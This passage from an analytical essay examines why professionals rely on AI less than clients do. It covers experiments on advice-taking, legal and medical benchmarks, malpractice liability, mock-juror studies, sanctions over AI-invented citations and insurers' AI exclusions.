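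Logg and colleagues also compared 70 US national security professionals with 301 members of the public. Everyone estimated a man's weight from a photograph and forecast three events, such as whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union before July 2017. They then received advice, which they believed came from either an algorithm or other people, and could revise their answers. The public moved further towards the advice when they believed it came from an algorithm. The professionals gave little weight to advice from either source. As a result, among people given algorithmic advice, the public made more accurate forecasts than the professionals.

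Knowledge of AI errors can't easily explain this, because the professionals had no record of this algorithm's mistakes and discounted human advice as well. They seem to have been too sure of their own judgement. Ordinary people also give their own judgement extra weight. In another of the experiments, 88% of participants chose an algorithm's estimate over a stranger's, but only 66% chose it over their own. The accuracy result rests on three forecasts, though, and the advice was poor on one of them. That advice put the chance of sanctions over a cyber attack at 12%, and the sanctions came two days before the deadline.

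In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave 455 people eight financial decisions about matters such as credit cards, debt and retirement planning. Participants chose an option, read the AI's advice and could then change their minds. The AI recommended only good options, so the experiment involved no AI errors, and participants did not find out whether they had been right. The researchers treated the roughly 30% who rated their own financial skills highest as experts.

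In the last two decisions, these self-rated experts accepted 38.2% of the AI's recommendations, compared with 73.4% for everyone else. For a second group, the AI had earlier declined to advise on two decisions, which the researchers call abstention. Experts in that group accepted more of the final recommendations (53.3%), and the others accepted slightly fewer (68.1%). Wolczynski and colleagues favour the explanation that weighing advice against your own opinion is tiring, and that experts benefit from a break because they have more of an opinion to weigh. Experts who received advice every time also became less willing to accept it as the decisions went on, even though it never contained an error.

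Each decision had two good options, and if a participant had already picked one, the AI recommended the other, so an expert who kept her first choice lost nothing. The experts were members of the public who rated themselves highly, and a licensed adviser might behave differently. Still, it is hard to attribute the 35-point gap to AI errors, because the AI made none.

The best evidence on working professionals comes from radiologists. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) paid 227 of them to read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The researchers measured accuracy by agreement with five experienced chest specialists. The AI, which came from a 2019 project and used only the X-ray, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Yet its predictions didn't improve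 the radiologists' average accuracy, whereas the clinical history did.

The radiologists' estimates moved towards the AI's predictions, and in a survey afterwards only 16% called the AI inaccurate. But they made two mistakes when combining its predictions with their own readings. They gave the AI too little weight, which on its own would still have left them better off than having no AI, and they treated its predictions as evidence independent of their own readings.

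The second mistake can make a doctor overconfident. Suppose a radiologist starts with even odds, notices a faint shadow and raises the odds of disease to four to one, and the AI gives the same odds. If the two had separate evidence, the combined odds would be sixteen to one, a probability of 94%. But if both estimates are based on the same shadow, the AI adds almost no information, and the probability should stay near 80%. In the experiment, AI help improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a patient didn't have a condition and reduced it when its prediction was uncertain.

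So a radiologist can have a fair idea of how accurate an AI is in general and still misjudge when to follow it. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, hospitals should usually give a case either to the AI or to a radiologist, and rarely to a radiologist with the AI's help. In a press release from RSNA (2025), the Radiological Society of North America, the physician Eric Topol and the computer scientist Pranav Rajpurkar also call for separate roles. Rajpurkar describes the field as "stuck between distrust and dependence". (He is also one of Agarwal's co-authors, so these aren't two independent opinions.)

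Radiologists who judge their own accuracy well seem to get more from AI. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the same experiment across 15 findings and measured how closely each radiologist's confidence matched their accuracy when working alone. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those with a closer match improved more with AI, by about half a percentage point for each standard deviation in the match. Average accuracy rose only from 90.09% to 90.61%. These effects are small, and they are associations, so training radiologists to judge themselves better might not produce the same gain.

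In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) used hospital records covering 117,063 scans to follow 389 radiologists in one American health system as it introduced an AI tool that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the AI flagged in the first year and 12% by the second, and the rate then levelled off. They may have learned from experience that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking so carefully. Patients' death rates stayed roughly the same, which is reassuring but would probably not reveal a modest rise in errors.

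A rejection rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the flags were false. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite a pooled estimate that tools of this kind find 88% of clots and clear 86% of scans without one. If one scan in ten shows a clot, such a tool would flag 88 real clots and 126 false ones in 1,000 scans, and a careful radiologist would reject more than half of its flags. A 12% rejection rate would be alarmingly low if the hospital's tool performed like that, but could be about right if it was much more accurate.

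Even after years of use, some of the radiologists rejected half of the AI's flags while others accepted nearly all of them, and length of experience was not clearly related to either habit. If knowledge of the AI's errors were guiding them, years of using the same tool in the same hospitals should have made their decisions more alike.

### How accurate AI is against professionals now

One of the more careful comparisons of AI with professionals comes from law. In July 2025, Vals AI, which tests AI products, put 200 questions about American law to ChatGPT and three specialist tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage). Lawyers from an American firm answered the same questions and could use any research tools except generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians then scored the answers without knowing who or what had written them. Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, the quality of the cited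 sources for 40% and presentation for 10%.

In a study of legal research, the AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall and the lawyers 69%. On accuracy alone, the AI products averaged 80% and the lawyers 71% (Scott, 2025, *AI beats lawyers at legal research, study finds*). The lawyers took about 25 minutes per question, while ChatGPT answered almost instantly and the specialist tools within five minutes (Mondaq, *Human vs Machine vs Legal Machine*).

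The lawyers did better on four of the ten types of question, especially those that required judgement or an understanding of context. They also gave fewer answers that scored zero. A client would rather have an incomplete answer than a worthless one, so the average scores may slightly overstate the AI's performance. However, some of the AI products' failures were technical and produced no answer that could mislead a client.

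Vals AI has customers among the companies it tested, and it lets vendors withdraw before publication. None of the market leaders in legal research were in the report, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* (2025). The researchers asked each AI product every question at least three times, but they never asked a follow-up or added context, as a lawyer normally would. The test dates from July 2025 and is already old, so the AI's 80% is best read as a minimum for current models.

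A lawyer who is right 71% of the time can still catch 80% of the mistakes in an AI's work, because checking an answer is often easier than producing it. If the AI cites a case, the lawyer can look it up and find out within a minute whether it exists. A radiologist who doubts an AI's reading usually has only the same X-ray to look at again. The professional's advantage in catching errors therefore depends on having something independent to check against, and it should be larger for a legal citation than for a shadow on a lung. It will be smaller when the AI cites a real case but misreads it, because then the lawyer has to read the case properly.

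*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) reports that the best models now match or beat doctors on difficult diagnostic problems. It still concludes that they are not safe to decide on their own how urgently patients need care, because real patients describe their problems incompletely and the models often fail to get the missing details. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) finds that models stick too closely to the patient's first complaint when information arrives in stages, as it does in an emergency department.

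Psychiatry shows the same split between gathering information and using it. *MentalHospital* (2026) compares 12 language models, 14 medical trainees and 8 experts in simulated consultations. On five objective measures of clinical competence, the trainees outscored the strongest specialist medical model by an average of 27 percentage points, and the experts outscored it by 37. The experts also interviewed patients more skilfully than the models did. But the best models scored higher than the experts for the rigour of their diagnoses (3.14 against 2.54) and the suitability of their treatments (3.48 against 2.96). A psychiatrist could sensibly interview the patient herself and ask an AI for a second opinion on the diagnosis, whereas a patient who uses the AI alone also relies on its weaker interviewing.

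Financial advice has no comparison as direct as the one by Vals AI. Wolczynski and colleagues fixed the quality of the advice in advance, so their experiment can't show how often a chatbot would get it right. They note that advisers may wait months or years to see how an investment turns out. A lawyer can check a citation the same day, but an adviser may need a decade of experience to learn how often an AI gives bad investment advice. Even then, returns are an imperfect guide, because a good recommendation can lose money and a bad one can make it.

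*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is a more general test of how often models guess, with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and business. In October 2026 the researchers' employer, Artificial Analysis, removed the questions that had become too easy, and it now publishes results for the harder version, v1.1. The most accurate model on that version, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, answers 79% of the questions correctly.

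The firm also publishes what it calls a hallucination rate. This is how often a model gave a wrong answer, rather than a partial answer or an admission that it didn't know, on the questions it failed to answer correctly. In November 2026 the firm put this rate at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting. The rate for Google's Gemini 4 Argon is 4%.

Claude Fable 5.2 has a net score of 67. If that is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, as its scale suggests, then about 12% of all the model's answers are wrong, not 59%, and another 9% are incomplete or unanswered. The questions are also deliberately hard, so a client who asks a chatbot about a common illness or a tenancy deposit should meet far fewer errors.

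Professionals and clients may want different things from a model. One model might answer 79% of questions correctly and 12% incorrectly, and decline to answer the rest. Another might answer 60% correctly and 2% incorrectly, and decline the rest. With the catch rates from the earlier example, a client would act on wrong answers to 9.6% of his questions using the first model and 1.6% using the second, so he is probably better off with the second, more cautious model. A professional would act on wrong answers to only 2.4% of her questions using the first model, and she may reasonably prefer it because it would give her nearly a third more right answers than the second.

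### Whether professionals' opinions keep up

*AA-Omniscience* (Artificial Analysis, 2025) reports that when the benchmark appeared in November 2025, all but three of the models tested were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. The best accuracy on an early copy of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard was 56%, by Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview. On a later copy, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 67%. The current 79% is on the harder set of questions, so the real improvement is larger than the difference between the scores. A lawyer or doctor who tried a chatbot in late 2025 and gave up on it is judging a version that has since been replaced.

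Published research is also slow. Bean and colleagues' 2026 paper reports results from models in use in autumn 2024. Even a doctor who reads the journals conscientiously will be a year or more behind, and may tell her patients about failures that have since become rarer.

Professionals can give bad advice if their view of AI errors is out of date. Suppose the AI in the first example improves until it errs in 1% of answers. The client who catches 20% of errors now acts on wrong answers 0.8% of the time. If each error still costs $600, he loses about $5 per answer and gains $20, so using the AI alone has become worthwhile. It would be worthwhile even if the remaining errors were too subtle for him to catch any, since he would then lose $6 per answer. A professional who still believes the error rate is 5% would advise him against using it.

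Professionals can keep up with changes in an AI's error rate if they keep checking its answers and count the errors they find. If 5% of answers are wrong and a professional catches 80% of errors, she has less than a 2% chance of finding none in 100 answers. If she does find none, she can be fairly sure that the AI has improved. At 20 questions a week, this takes five weeks. A client who asks ten questions a year would need ten years, and because he catches so few errors, finding none would be much weaker evidence of improvement. But few professionals keep such a count, and the calculation works only for kinds of question that come up often. A doctor can't infer much about an AI's accuracy on rare drugs from 100 answers about common ones.

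The radiologists in Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues' study took about a year to settle into a steady rate of disagreement with their AI, whose core functions hardly changed during that time. Chatbots change every few months. Doctors also have little chance to test the chatbots their patients use, which are the AI that worries them most. A hospital radiologist can follow up the cases her own software flagged, but a doctor whose patient brings in a chatbot's advice often doesn't know which model wrote it or what the patient told it.

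## How liability changes the decision to use AI

A doctor can know how often an AI is right, expect its advice to help her patient, and still decline to follow it because the patient could sue her if it went wrong. Patients who follow the same advice at home also suffer when it is wrong, but nobody can sue them for following it. Liability could therefore make professionals rely on AI less than clients do, even if both trust it equally. It may also encourage doctors to follow AI. In experiments, mock jurors often judged doctors who overruled an AI more harshly than doctors who followed it.

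### When following AI advice is negligent

In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the legal scholars Price, Gerke and Cohen asked when a doctor who uses AI would be liable for malpractice, which requires both substandard care and an injury. They imagined a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital uses an AI to recommend doses of a chemotherapy drug. The AI can recommend the usual dose or an unusual one, its advice can be right or wrong for this patient, and the doctor can follow or reject it, which makes eight scenarios.

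| AI recommends | Doctor | If the AI is right | If the AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual dose | Follows | No harm, no liability | Harm, but no liability |
| Usual dose | Rejects | Harm and liability | No harm, no liability |
| Unusual dose | Follows | No harm, no liability | Harm and liability |
| Unusual dose | Rejects | Harm, but no liability | No harm, no liability |

The patient comes to harm in four of the eight scenarios. The doctor is liable in two of those, both times because she gave the unusual dose. She followed the AI in one case and overruled it in the other, so the AI's advice makes no difference to her liability. Under these rules, a doctor who wants to avoid lawsuits should give the usual dose whatever the AI recommends.

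In a passage quoted in AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, Price and colleagues write that the "safest" way to use medical AI is as a "confirmatory tool" that supports decisions doctors already make. But patients gain most when AI correctly recommends something their doctor would not have tried, which is also when the doctor has the strongest legal reason to ignore it.

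According to HealthExec, they predicted that doctors would be able to defend an unusual treatment by citing an AI's advice well before courts held anyone liable for rejecting such advice. Eventually, using AI might become part of the standard of care.

The law has moved less than that since 2019. Sara Gerke, one of the three, told Medical Economics (2025) that doctors and hospitals still carry the liability. Her team also held focus groups with 18 American and European surgeons, who generally accepted that the final responsibility was theirs even when they used AI. They didn't yet regard AI as part of the standard of care, but many expected it to become so. Courts have had few chances to settle the matter. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated cases on the ground that there are still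 too few real ones.

The standard of care has become more flexible. Tacconelli and colleagues explain that courts in the United States and Germany once tied it closely to what doctors customarily do, but now put more weight on what a competent doctor would do with the knowledge and resources available. An AI that a hospital uses every day is arguably one of those resources. If courts accept that, doctors would find it easier to defend following the AI and harder to defend ignoring it.

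States have also begun to pass laws on AI in healthcare. Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025, but licensed therapists there can still use AI for administrative work. AJMC (2026), a managed care journal, reports that the companies that develop AI may be better able to avoid liability than the radiologists who use it.

### Why a professional might decline good advice

Suppose an AI recommends something that departs from usual practice. Following such advice makes clients $1,000 better off on average, even after counting the times it is wrong. The professional gains $50, perhaps because the AI saves her time, but she also faces a 1% chance of a $20,000 loss that her insurance doesn't cover, which costs her $200 on average. She would be $150 worse off, so she declines the advice, although her client would want her to follow it.

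The professional trusts the AI, because she believes its advice is worth $1,000 to the client, but she doesn't rely on it. A client who got the same advice from a chatbot at home would follow it. The $1,000 already accounts for the harm he would bear if the advice went wrong, and he wouldn't owe anyone compensation.

In principle the client could pay her to take the risk. An extra $200 would more than cover her shortfall and leave him $800 ahead. But he is buying a credence good, so he can't easily tell whether the unusual advice is worth $1,000 or nothing. He usually can't promise not to sue, either. American courts generally refuse to enforce a patient's advance waiver of negligence claims, and the American Bar Association's model rules bar lawyers from limiting malpractice liability in advance unless another lawyer advises the client.

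Insurance, shared liability or a change in the law could change whether she uses AI and how carefully she checks its advice. Suppose checking takes $30 worth of her time and halves the chance of a loss. It is well worth doing, because it saves $100 on average. The table shows her average gain or loss under five arrangements.

| Arrangement | Follows without checking | Checks, then follows | Her best choice |
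|---|---|---|---|
| She bears the whole loss | –$150 | –$80 | Decline the advice |
| Insurance pays 90% of the loss | +$30 | +$10 | Follow without checking |
| The AI's developer pays half | –$50 | –$30 | Decline the advice |
| Safe harbour for using any approved AI | +$50 | +$20 | Follow without checking |
| Safe harbour only if she checks | –$150 | +$20 | Check, then follow |

Insurance makes her willing to use the AI but removes most of her reason to check it, because a check costs $30 and now saves her only $10. She is also willing only if her premium doesn't depend on how often she follows unusual advice. If the insurer charged her the full $200 each time she did, she would have the same incentives as without insurance.

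Sharing the loss with the developer helps only if the professional's own share becomes small enough. She gains just $50 from the advice, so she will not use it unchecked unless others bear more than three-quarters of the $200 loss. Shared liability also gives the developer a reason to make the AI more accurate, because it pays for some of the errors. The table leaves out this advantage.

A safe harbour is a legal rule that protects people from liability if they meet set conditions. If the only condition is that a professional uses an approved AI, she has no financial reason to check its advice. If the condition is that she checks the advice, she does better by checking and following it than by declining it. Either way, clients give up their compensation. In this example they are still better off, because the advice is worth far more than the compensation they lose, but a safe harbour for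 advice worth only $100 on average could leave them worse off.

The example assumes that she knows the risk is 1% and cares only about averages. Many professionals don't know the risk, and most people would pay something to avoid a small chance of losing $20,000, so real professionals may be more cautious than this one. It also assumes that declining the advice has no downside for her, but the evidence on jurors casts doubt on that.

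### How jurors judge doctors who overrule AI

In American malpractice trials, a jury usually decides whether the doctor was negligent, and jurors may not reason like legal scholars. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) describes a March 2020 experiment in which about 2,000 US adults each read one of the four versions of the ovarian cancer story in which the patient is harmed. The usual dose was 900 mg every three weeks, and the unusual dose was five times that. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, with higher ratings meaning less liability.

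Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with American adults, German adults and German doctors. The doctors are a useful group because German courts appoint independent medical experts, whose opinions often decide the case. These are the average ratings from the two studies.

| Version of the story | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German doctors | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
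| AI recommends usual dose, doctor follows | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| AI recommends usual dose, doctor rejects | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |
| AI recommends unusual dose, doctor follows | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| AI recommends unusual dose, doctor rejects | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |

The Americans in the 2020 study rated doctors who gave the usual 900 mg at 5.77 if the AI had recommended that dose, but only 4.55 if it had recommended the higher one. The treatment and the harm were the same in both stories. Under Price and colleagues' analysis, neither doctor is liable, so jurors may protect doctors who reject unusual advice less than the law does in theory.

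The Americans in 2020 also thought slightly better of doctors who followed the AI's unusual advice than of those who rejected it. In the later samples, the ratings for these two decisions were statistically equivalent. Every sample gave its lowest rating to doctors who rejected the AI when it recommended the usual dose, although among the German adults this rating did not differ reliably from the ratings for the two decisions about the unusual dose.

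The penalty for overruling an AI seems to be getting smaller. Among Americans, the gap between following and rejecting advice to give the usual dose fell from 1.9 points in 2020 to 0.7 in 2023. People may have learned that AI makes mistakes, but this is only a guess because the studies recruited different samples.

Participants gave ratings rather than verdicts, and only one of the sixteen average ratings falls below the midpoint of 4. They heard no expert witnesses, who in a real trial would argue over whether the doctor should have followed the AI. In 2020 a third of participants failed the comprehension checks, though including their answers doesn't change the result. All the evidence comes from one story about one drug. The German doctors worked at four academic hospitals, and may be more comfortable with new technology than the experts whom courts appoint.

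Radiology provides a second set of experiments, in which the AI's advice is a finding on a scan. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study by Michael Bernstein and colleagues in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors. In one case, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the case didn't mention AI, compared with half when an AI had also missed the bleed and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it.

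Information about the AI's errors made participants more lenient toward the radiologist. Some of those who read that both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed were also told the AI's false omission rate, which is the share of its all-clear results that are wrong. A third of them sided with the patient, compared with half of those who weren't told the rate. Bernstein suspects that people tend to think of AI as magic that never makes mistakes. If he is right, the public's overconfidence in AI harms professionals, because jurors come from the same public that struggles to spot AI errors and may blame a radiologist for disagreeing with software that is often wrong.

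Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a follow-up study that the same group published in March 2026. In it, 282 mock jurors considered a similar case, in which the AI flagged a scan but the radiologist wrongly concluded that there was no bleed. Nearly 75% said she had failed in her duty of care if she had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 53% if she had also read it beforehand. She made the same mistake in both versions, so the difference reflects how careful she appeared. However, reading every scan twice takes time that radiologists could spend on other patients.

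These results change the earlier example, because declining the AI's advice may also carry some risk of a $20,000 loss. Following the advice costs her $150 on average. Declining it costs the same on average if the chance of that loss is 0.75%, and if the chance is higher, she is better off following the AI. The 1% risk of following the advice is therefore not enough by itself to show whether liability discourages using the AI.

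Liability can even make professionals rely on AI too much. Suppose an AI flags a spot on a scan, and the radiologist thinks there is a 1% chance that it is disease. Finding the disease early would be worth $30,000 to the patient, so a follow-up scan is worth $300 to him on average. The scan would cost him $400 in money and worry, so he is better off without it. Ordering it takes only $10 of the radiologist's time. If she dismisses the flag and the patient does have the disease, there is a one in four chance that he wins $20,000 from her, so dismissing it costs her $50 on average. She therefore orders the scan, even though she is 99% sure that the AI is wrong.

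Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology studies, makes this argument about real practice, and says that patients then bear the anxiety and discomfort of the extra tests while everyone pays for them. The argument suggests another reason why the hospital radiologists with the blood-clot software rejected fewer of its flags over time. They may have decided that disagreeing with it was too risky.

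### How strongly doctors respond to lawsuits

Studies with mock jurors can show which decisions might look bad in court, but not how much doctors change their practice as a result. The economists Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber measured this in the US military's health system. The National Bureau of Economic Research summarises their study in *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued*. Active-duty patients could not sue over care in a military hospital, but their spouses and children could, as could anyone treated in a civilian hospital.

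Directly comparing soldiers with their families would be misleading because soldiers tend to be younger and fitter. Frakes and Gruber therefore also looked at places where the military had closed a base hospital. Soldiers there moved to civilian hospitals and gained the right to sue, while their families could sue both before and after the closure. If spending on soldiers' care then rose by more than spending on their families' care, the threat of lawsuits was the likely reason.

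"Defensive Medicine: Evidence from Military Immunity" estimated that removing the possibility of a lawsuit cut spending on hospital stays by 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. On a $10,000 stay, that would mean doctors provided about $500 of care because they might be sued. This fairly modest effect suggests that most of what doctors do in hospitals has other causes.

The figure may be too low for private practice. When a soldier's spouse sues over care in a military hospital, the federal government is the defendant and pays any damages, so a military doctor has less to fear than a private doctor whose own insurer would pay. The study doesn't measure the use of AI, but it does show that doctors respond to the threat of lawsuits by providing more care, and ordering a scan because an AI flagged something is one way to do that. Frakes and Gruber's result therefore fits better with doctors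 following too many of an AI's warnings than with doctors refusing to use AI.

### Sanctions on lawyers and duties on financial firms

Lawyers have real cases to go on as well as hypothetical ones. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains a public database of court decisions about material that an AI made up, most often citations to cases that don't exist. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported a total of about 712 decisions at the end of December 2025. By 10 October 2026 the database held 2,184, of which 1,492 were American.

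Those later figures come from Vaquill, a legal data company that downloaded and analysed the database. It counted 587 American entries involving lawyers, with 4 from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from the first nine months or so of 2026. About a fifth record a professional sanction. About 158 record a sum of money, with a median of $3,000, though some of these are the other side's legal fees rather than fines. The largest is about $110,000.

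Some penalties go beyond money. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. It said it might have been more lenient if they had admitted using AI when they tried to correct their filing. In September, New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer whose appeal contained police testimony that ChatGPT had invented, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.

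In these cases, judges punished lawyers for failing to check what they filed, and sometimes for covering up the failure. The American Bar Association took a similar position in its Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024. It said that lawyers may use generative AI, that how much they need to check depends on the tool and the task, and that managers at law firms must set clear policies on its use. It also said that lawyers may one day have to use such tools to do some tasks competently, much as AI could become part of a doctor's standard of care. The association doesn't license lawyers, but state bars base most of their rules on the association's.

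Penalties for unchecked work make AI a little more expensive to use, but rarely too expensive. Suppose a lawyer whose time is worth $300 an hour needs 40 minutes to look up the 20 citations in a brief, so checking costs her $200. If the penalty is $3,000, checking is worth the cost when the chance that a judge catches an invented citation is above one in fifteen. She could also lose her licence, so checking is worth it even when the chance is much lower. If the AI saved her five hours of research, she still saves more than four hours after checking.

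Paying for a specialist tool doesn't remove the need to check its answers. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study in which legal research tools that look up documents before answering still hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. In an April 2026 case, a lawyer told the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, that he had used CoCounsel, an AI tool made for lawyers. The court responded that the risk remains even with tools from trusted providers.

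Clients who go to court without a lawyer account for more of the American entries in Charlotin's list (885) than lawyers do. Most seem to receive light penalties. Charlotin lists many warnings, and in one Washington state case the court struck out the filing and imposed a $100 penalty. People without a lawyer have no licence to lose, but an invented citation can still damage their case. Their larger share doesn't show that they use AI less carefully than lawyers, because nobody counts the filings in which AI caused no trouble.

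These numbers may understate how well large firms are protected. An analysis of 114 American cases involving lawyers, published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, found that 90% of the firms were solo or small practices. Small firms have fewer colleagues to catch a mistake, although many American lawyers work in small firms anyway.

Financial firms are in much the same position as law firms. In Regulatory Notice 24-09, issued in June 2024, FINRA reminded brokerage firms that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool. A firm must supervise what its chatbot tells customers, as it supervises what its brokers tell them. A broker who passes on an AI's suggestion still needs a reasonable basis for thinking it serves the customer's interest.

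Firms can also be fined for exaggerating how much they use AI. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for false claims about their AI. Investment advice has no equivalent of Charlotin's database. Proving that a court case was invented is also much easier than proving that investment advice was bad.

### What insurers will pay for

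In the worked example, the professional declined good advice because her insurance didn't cover the loss. Whether real professionals are in that position depends on their policies. In *Protecting Your Organization from AI Insurance Exclusions*, Jeziorski (2026) reports that insurers are rapidly adding AI exclusions when companies renew their cyber, general liability, and errors and omissions policies, the last of which cover professional mistakes. Most older policies didn't mention AI, which left insurers and their customers to argue about whether it was covered after a claim.

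Some exclusions are very broad. Haynes Boone, a law firm that publishes advice for policyholders, quotes one from a real policy that removes cover for any claim "in any way involving" the customer's actual or alleged use of generative AI. If a surgeon's policy contained those words, her insurer could try to refuse a claim over a botched operation because she had used AI to type up the notes. Such an exclusion discourages doctors from using AI even for low-risk paperwork, which is what they mostly use it for. Haynes Boone says customers can negotiate these terms, but a large hospital will find this easier than a doctor working alone.

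Malpractice insurers have been slower to exclude AI. IA Magazine's *How Generative AI Is Reshaping Professional Liability Risk for Law Firms* reports that the vast majority of law firms' malpractice policies do not expressly exclude AI, and that insurers indicate they will cover claims involving AI if the firm used it appropriately. It is less clear whether they would cover a lawyer who filed invented citations without checking them. Insurance Insider US reports that lawyers could be among the first professionals to face tighter terms, after incidents including a filing by the large firm Sullivan & Cromwell with more than 40 AI errors.

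EPIC, an insurance broker, surveyed 13 lawyers' insurers for a report published in May 2026 and found the first rise in legal malpractice claims in five years. Most of the insurers planned to raise their rates. Snape reports in *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds* that seven of the 13 had seen more claims related to AI over the past year. The survey is small, EPIC makes money by arranging insurance, and it attributes much of the increase in rates to rising legal costs. But insurers are also asking law firms more questions about how they use AI. If insurers offer better terms to firms that check AI's work, they restore some of the incentive to check that insurance otherwise removes.

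Doctors seem to have better cover. The Doctors Company, a large malpractice insurer, had no AI exclusion in October 2025 and said it would still defend a doctor if AI played a part in a claim, according to another Medical Economics (2025) article. Other insurers were adding special terms or separate AI cover, some of which distinguished between tools approved by the US Food and Drug Administration and experimental ones. A doctor with cover like this would pay little of the loss herself, so the worked example would predict that she follows the AI's advice.

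### What professionals say about liability

Professionals often name liability as a concern about AI. For *Physicians' Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, Heinrichs, Kies and colleagues (2025) surveyed 498 German doctors, most of them radiologists, in 2021 and early 2022. More than 82% were concerned about liability for errors. When asked who should answer for a wrong diagnosis that involved AI, 63% named the doctor, 57% the manufacturer and 37% the hospital (they could choose more than one).

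About 90% of the same doctors saw AI as an aid to medical staff, 95% were interested in it, and nearly a third already used it for medical work. So a doctor can worry about liability and still want to use AI, and a survey that covers only doctors' worries will overstate how much liability holds them back. The patients in the endoscopy survey were about as worried as the doctors.

*Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu, Talwalkar and two colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 16 people in the United States who worked in medicine, law, journalism or the public sector, or had closely studied people who did. Several gave lawsuits, losing a licence or damage to their reputation as reasons to avoid AI. One lawyer said that judges may also hesitate to rely on AI because a bad decision could count against them in an election.

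Uncertainty about who would pay seems to matter as much as the amount. One participant said clinicians ask whether the programmer, the company, the hospital or the doctor is liable. Another said that someone with expensive malpractice insurance wouldn't want an AI telling them what to do "unless they're going to take the liability away". Both speakers were mainly researchers, so they were describing doctors' fears as close observers. Some companies that sell AI to law firms promise to cover losses from its errors, but one participant pointed out that the client still holds the lawyer responsible.

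The participants were happier to use AI for low-stakes work such as administration, where a mistake would rarely lead to a lawsuit. Liability could help explain why American doctors now mostly use AI for reading and paperwork. Administrative tasks are also easier for AI to do well, so liability can't be the only explanation.

A comparison between law and medicine suggests that liability is often not the deciding factor in whether professionals use AI. Lawyers increasingly use it to search the documents in a case, even though missing an important one or exposing a client's confidential information could have serious legal consequences. Doctors could use similar software to search patients' histories, but the medical participants said that few did. If liability were the deciding factor, lawyers should have been at least as reluctant as doctors.

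Yu and Talwalkar suggest that people trust AI more when its mistakes are easy to see, as when a lawyer can read a document that the software has found. The doctors weren't sure whether the tools were safe or what they added, and their legal position was less clear than the lawyers'. Lawyers know roughly what a court will do to them if they file something false, and they can avoid it by checking what they file. A doctor who can't tell what a court would blame her for doesn't know what to check, and may find it simpler not to use the AI.

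## Status, income and the right to give advice

Professionals who know AI's errors and fear lawsuits have reason to be careful with the AI they use themselves. If they also want to protect their status, they have reason to object when someone uses AI instead of paying them. That motive would explain why American doctors welcome AI in their own practices but want patients to leave clinical judgement to doctors. A sincere belief that patients can't spot AI's errors would explain it equally well, and doctors would give pollsters the same answers either way. The rules that professions ask for are better evidence of motive, and so is the effect of using AI on a professional's standing.

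### Why professions guard their work

The sociologist Andrew Abbott gave the best-known account of these contests in *The System of Professions* (1988). He called a profession's recognised control over a kind of work its jurisdiction. Professions claim jurisdiction in law, in public opinion and in the workplace, and one profession's gain is often another's loss. Some contests end in a division of labour, as when doctors kept diagnosis and had nurses carry out much of the treatment under their orders. Lawyers did something similar with paralegals. AI that types up a doctor's notes fits this arrangement easily, but a chatbot that diagnoses a patient at home does not, because no doctor directs it.

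Licensing gives legal force to a profession's claim over who may give advice. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often want regulation because the state can keep their rivals out. In 2013 the economists Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger estimated that American workers who need a licence earn about 18% more than similar workers who don't. In 2016 Kleiner and three colleagues compared states that let nurse practitioners (nurses with advanced training) prescribe freely with states that limit their prescribing. The limits raised the price of a child's routine check-up by 3% to 16%, and the researchers found no effect on infant deaths or malpractice premiums. These are blunt measures of quality, though, since few check-ups prevent a death.

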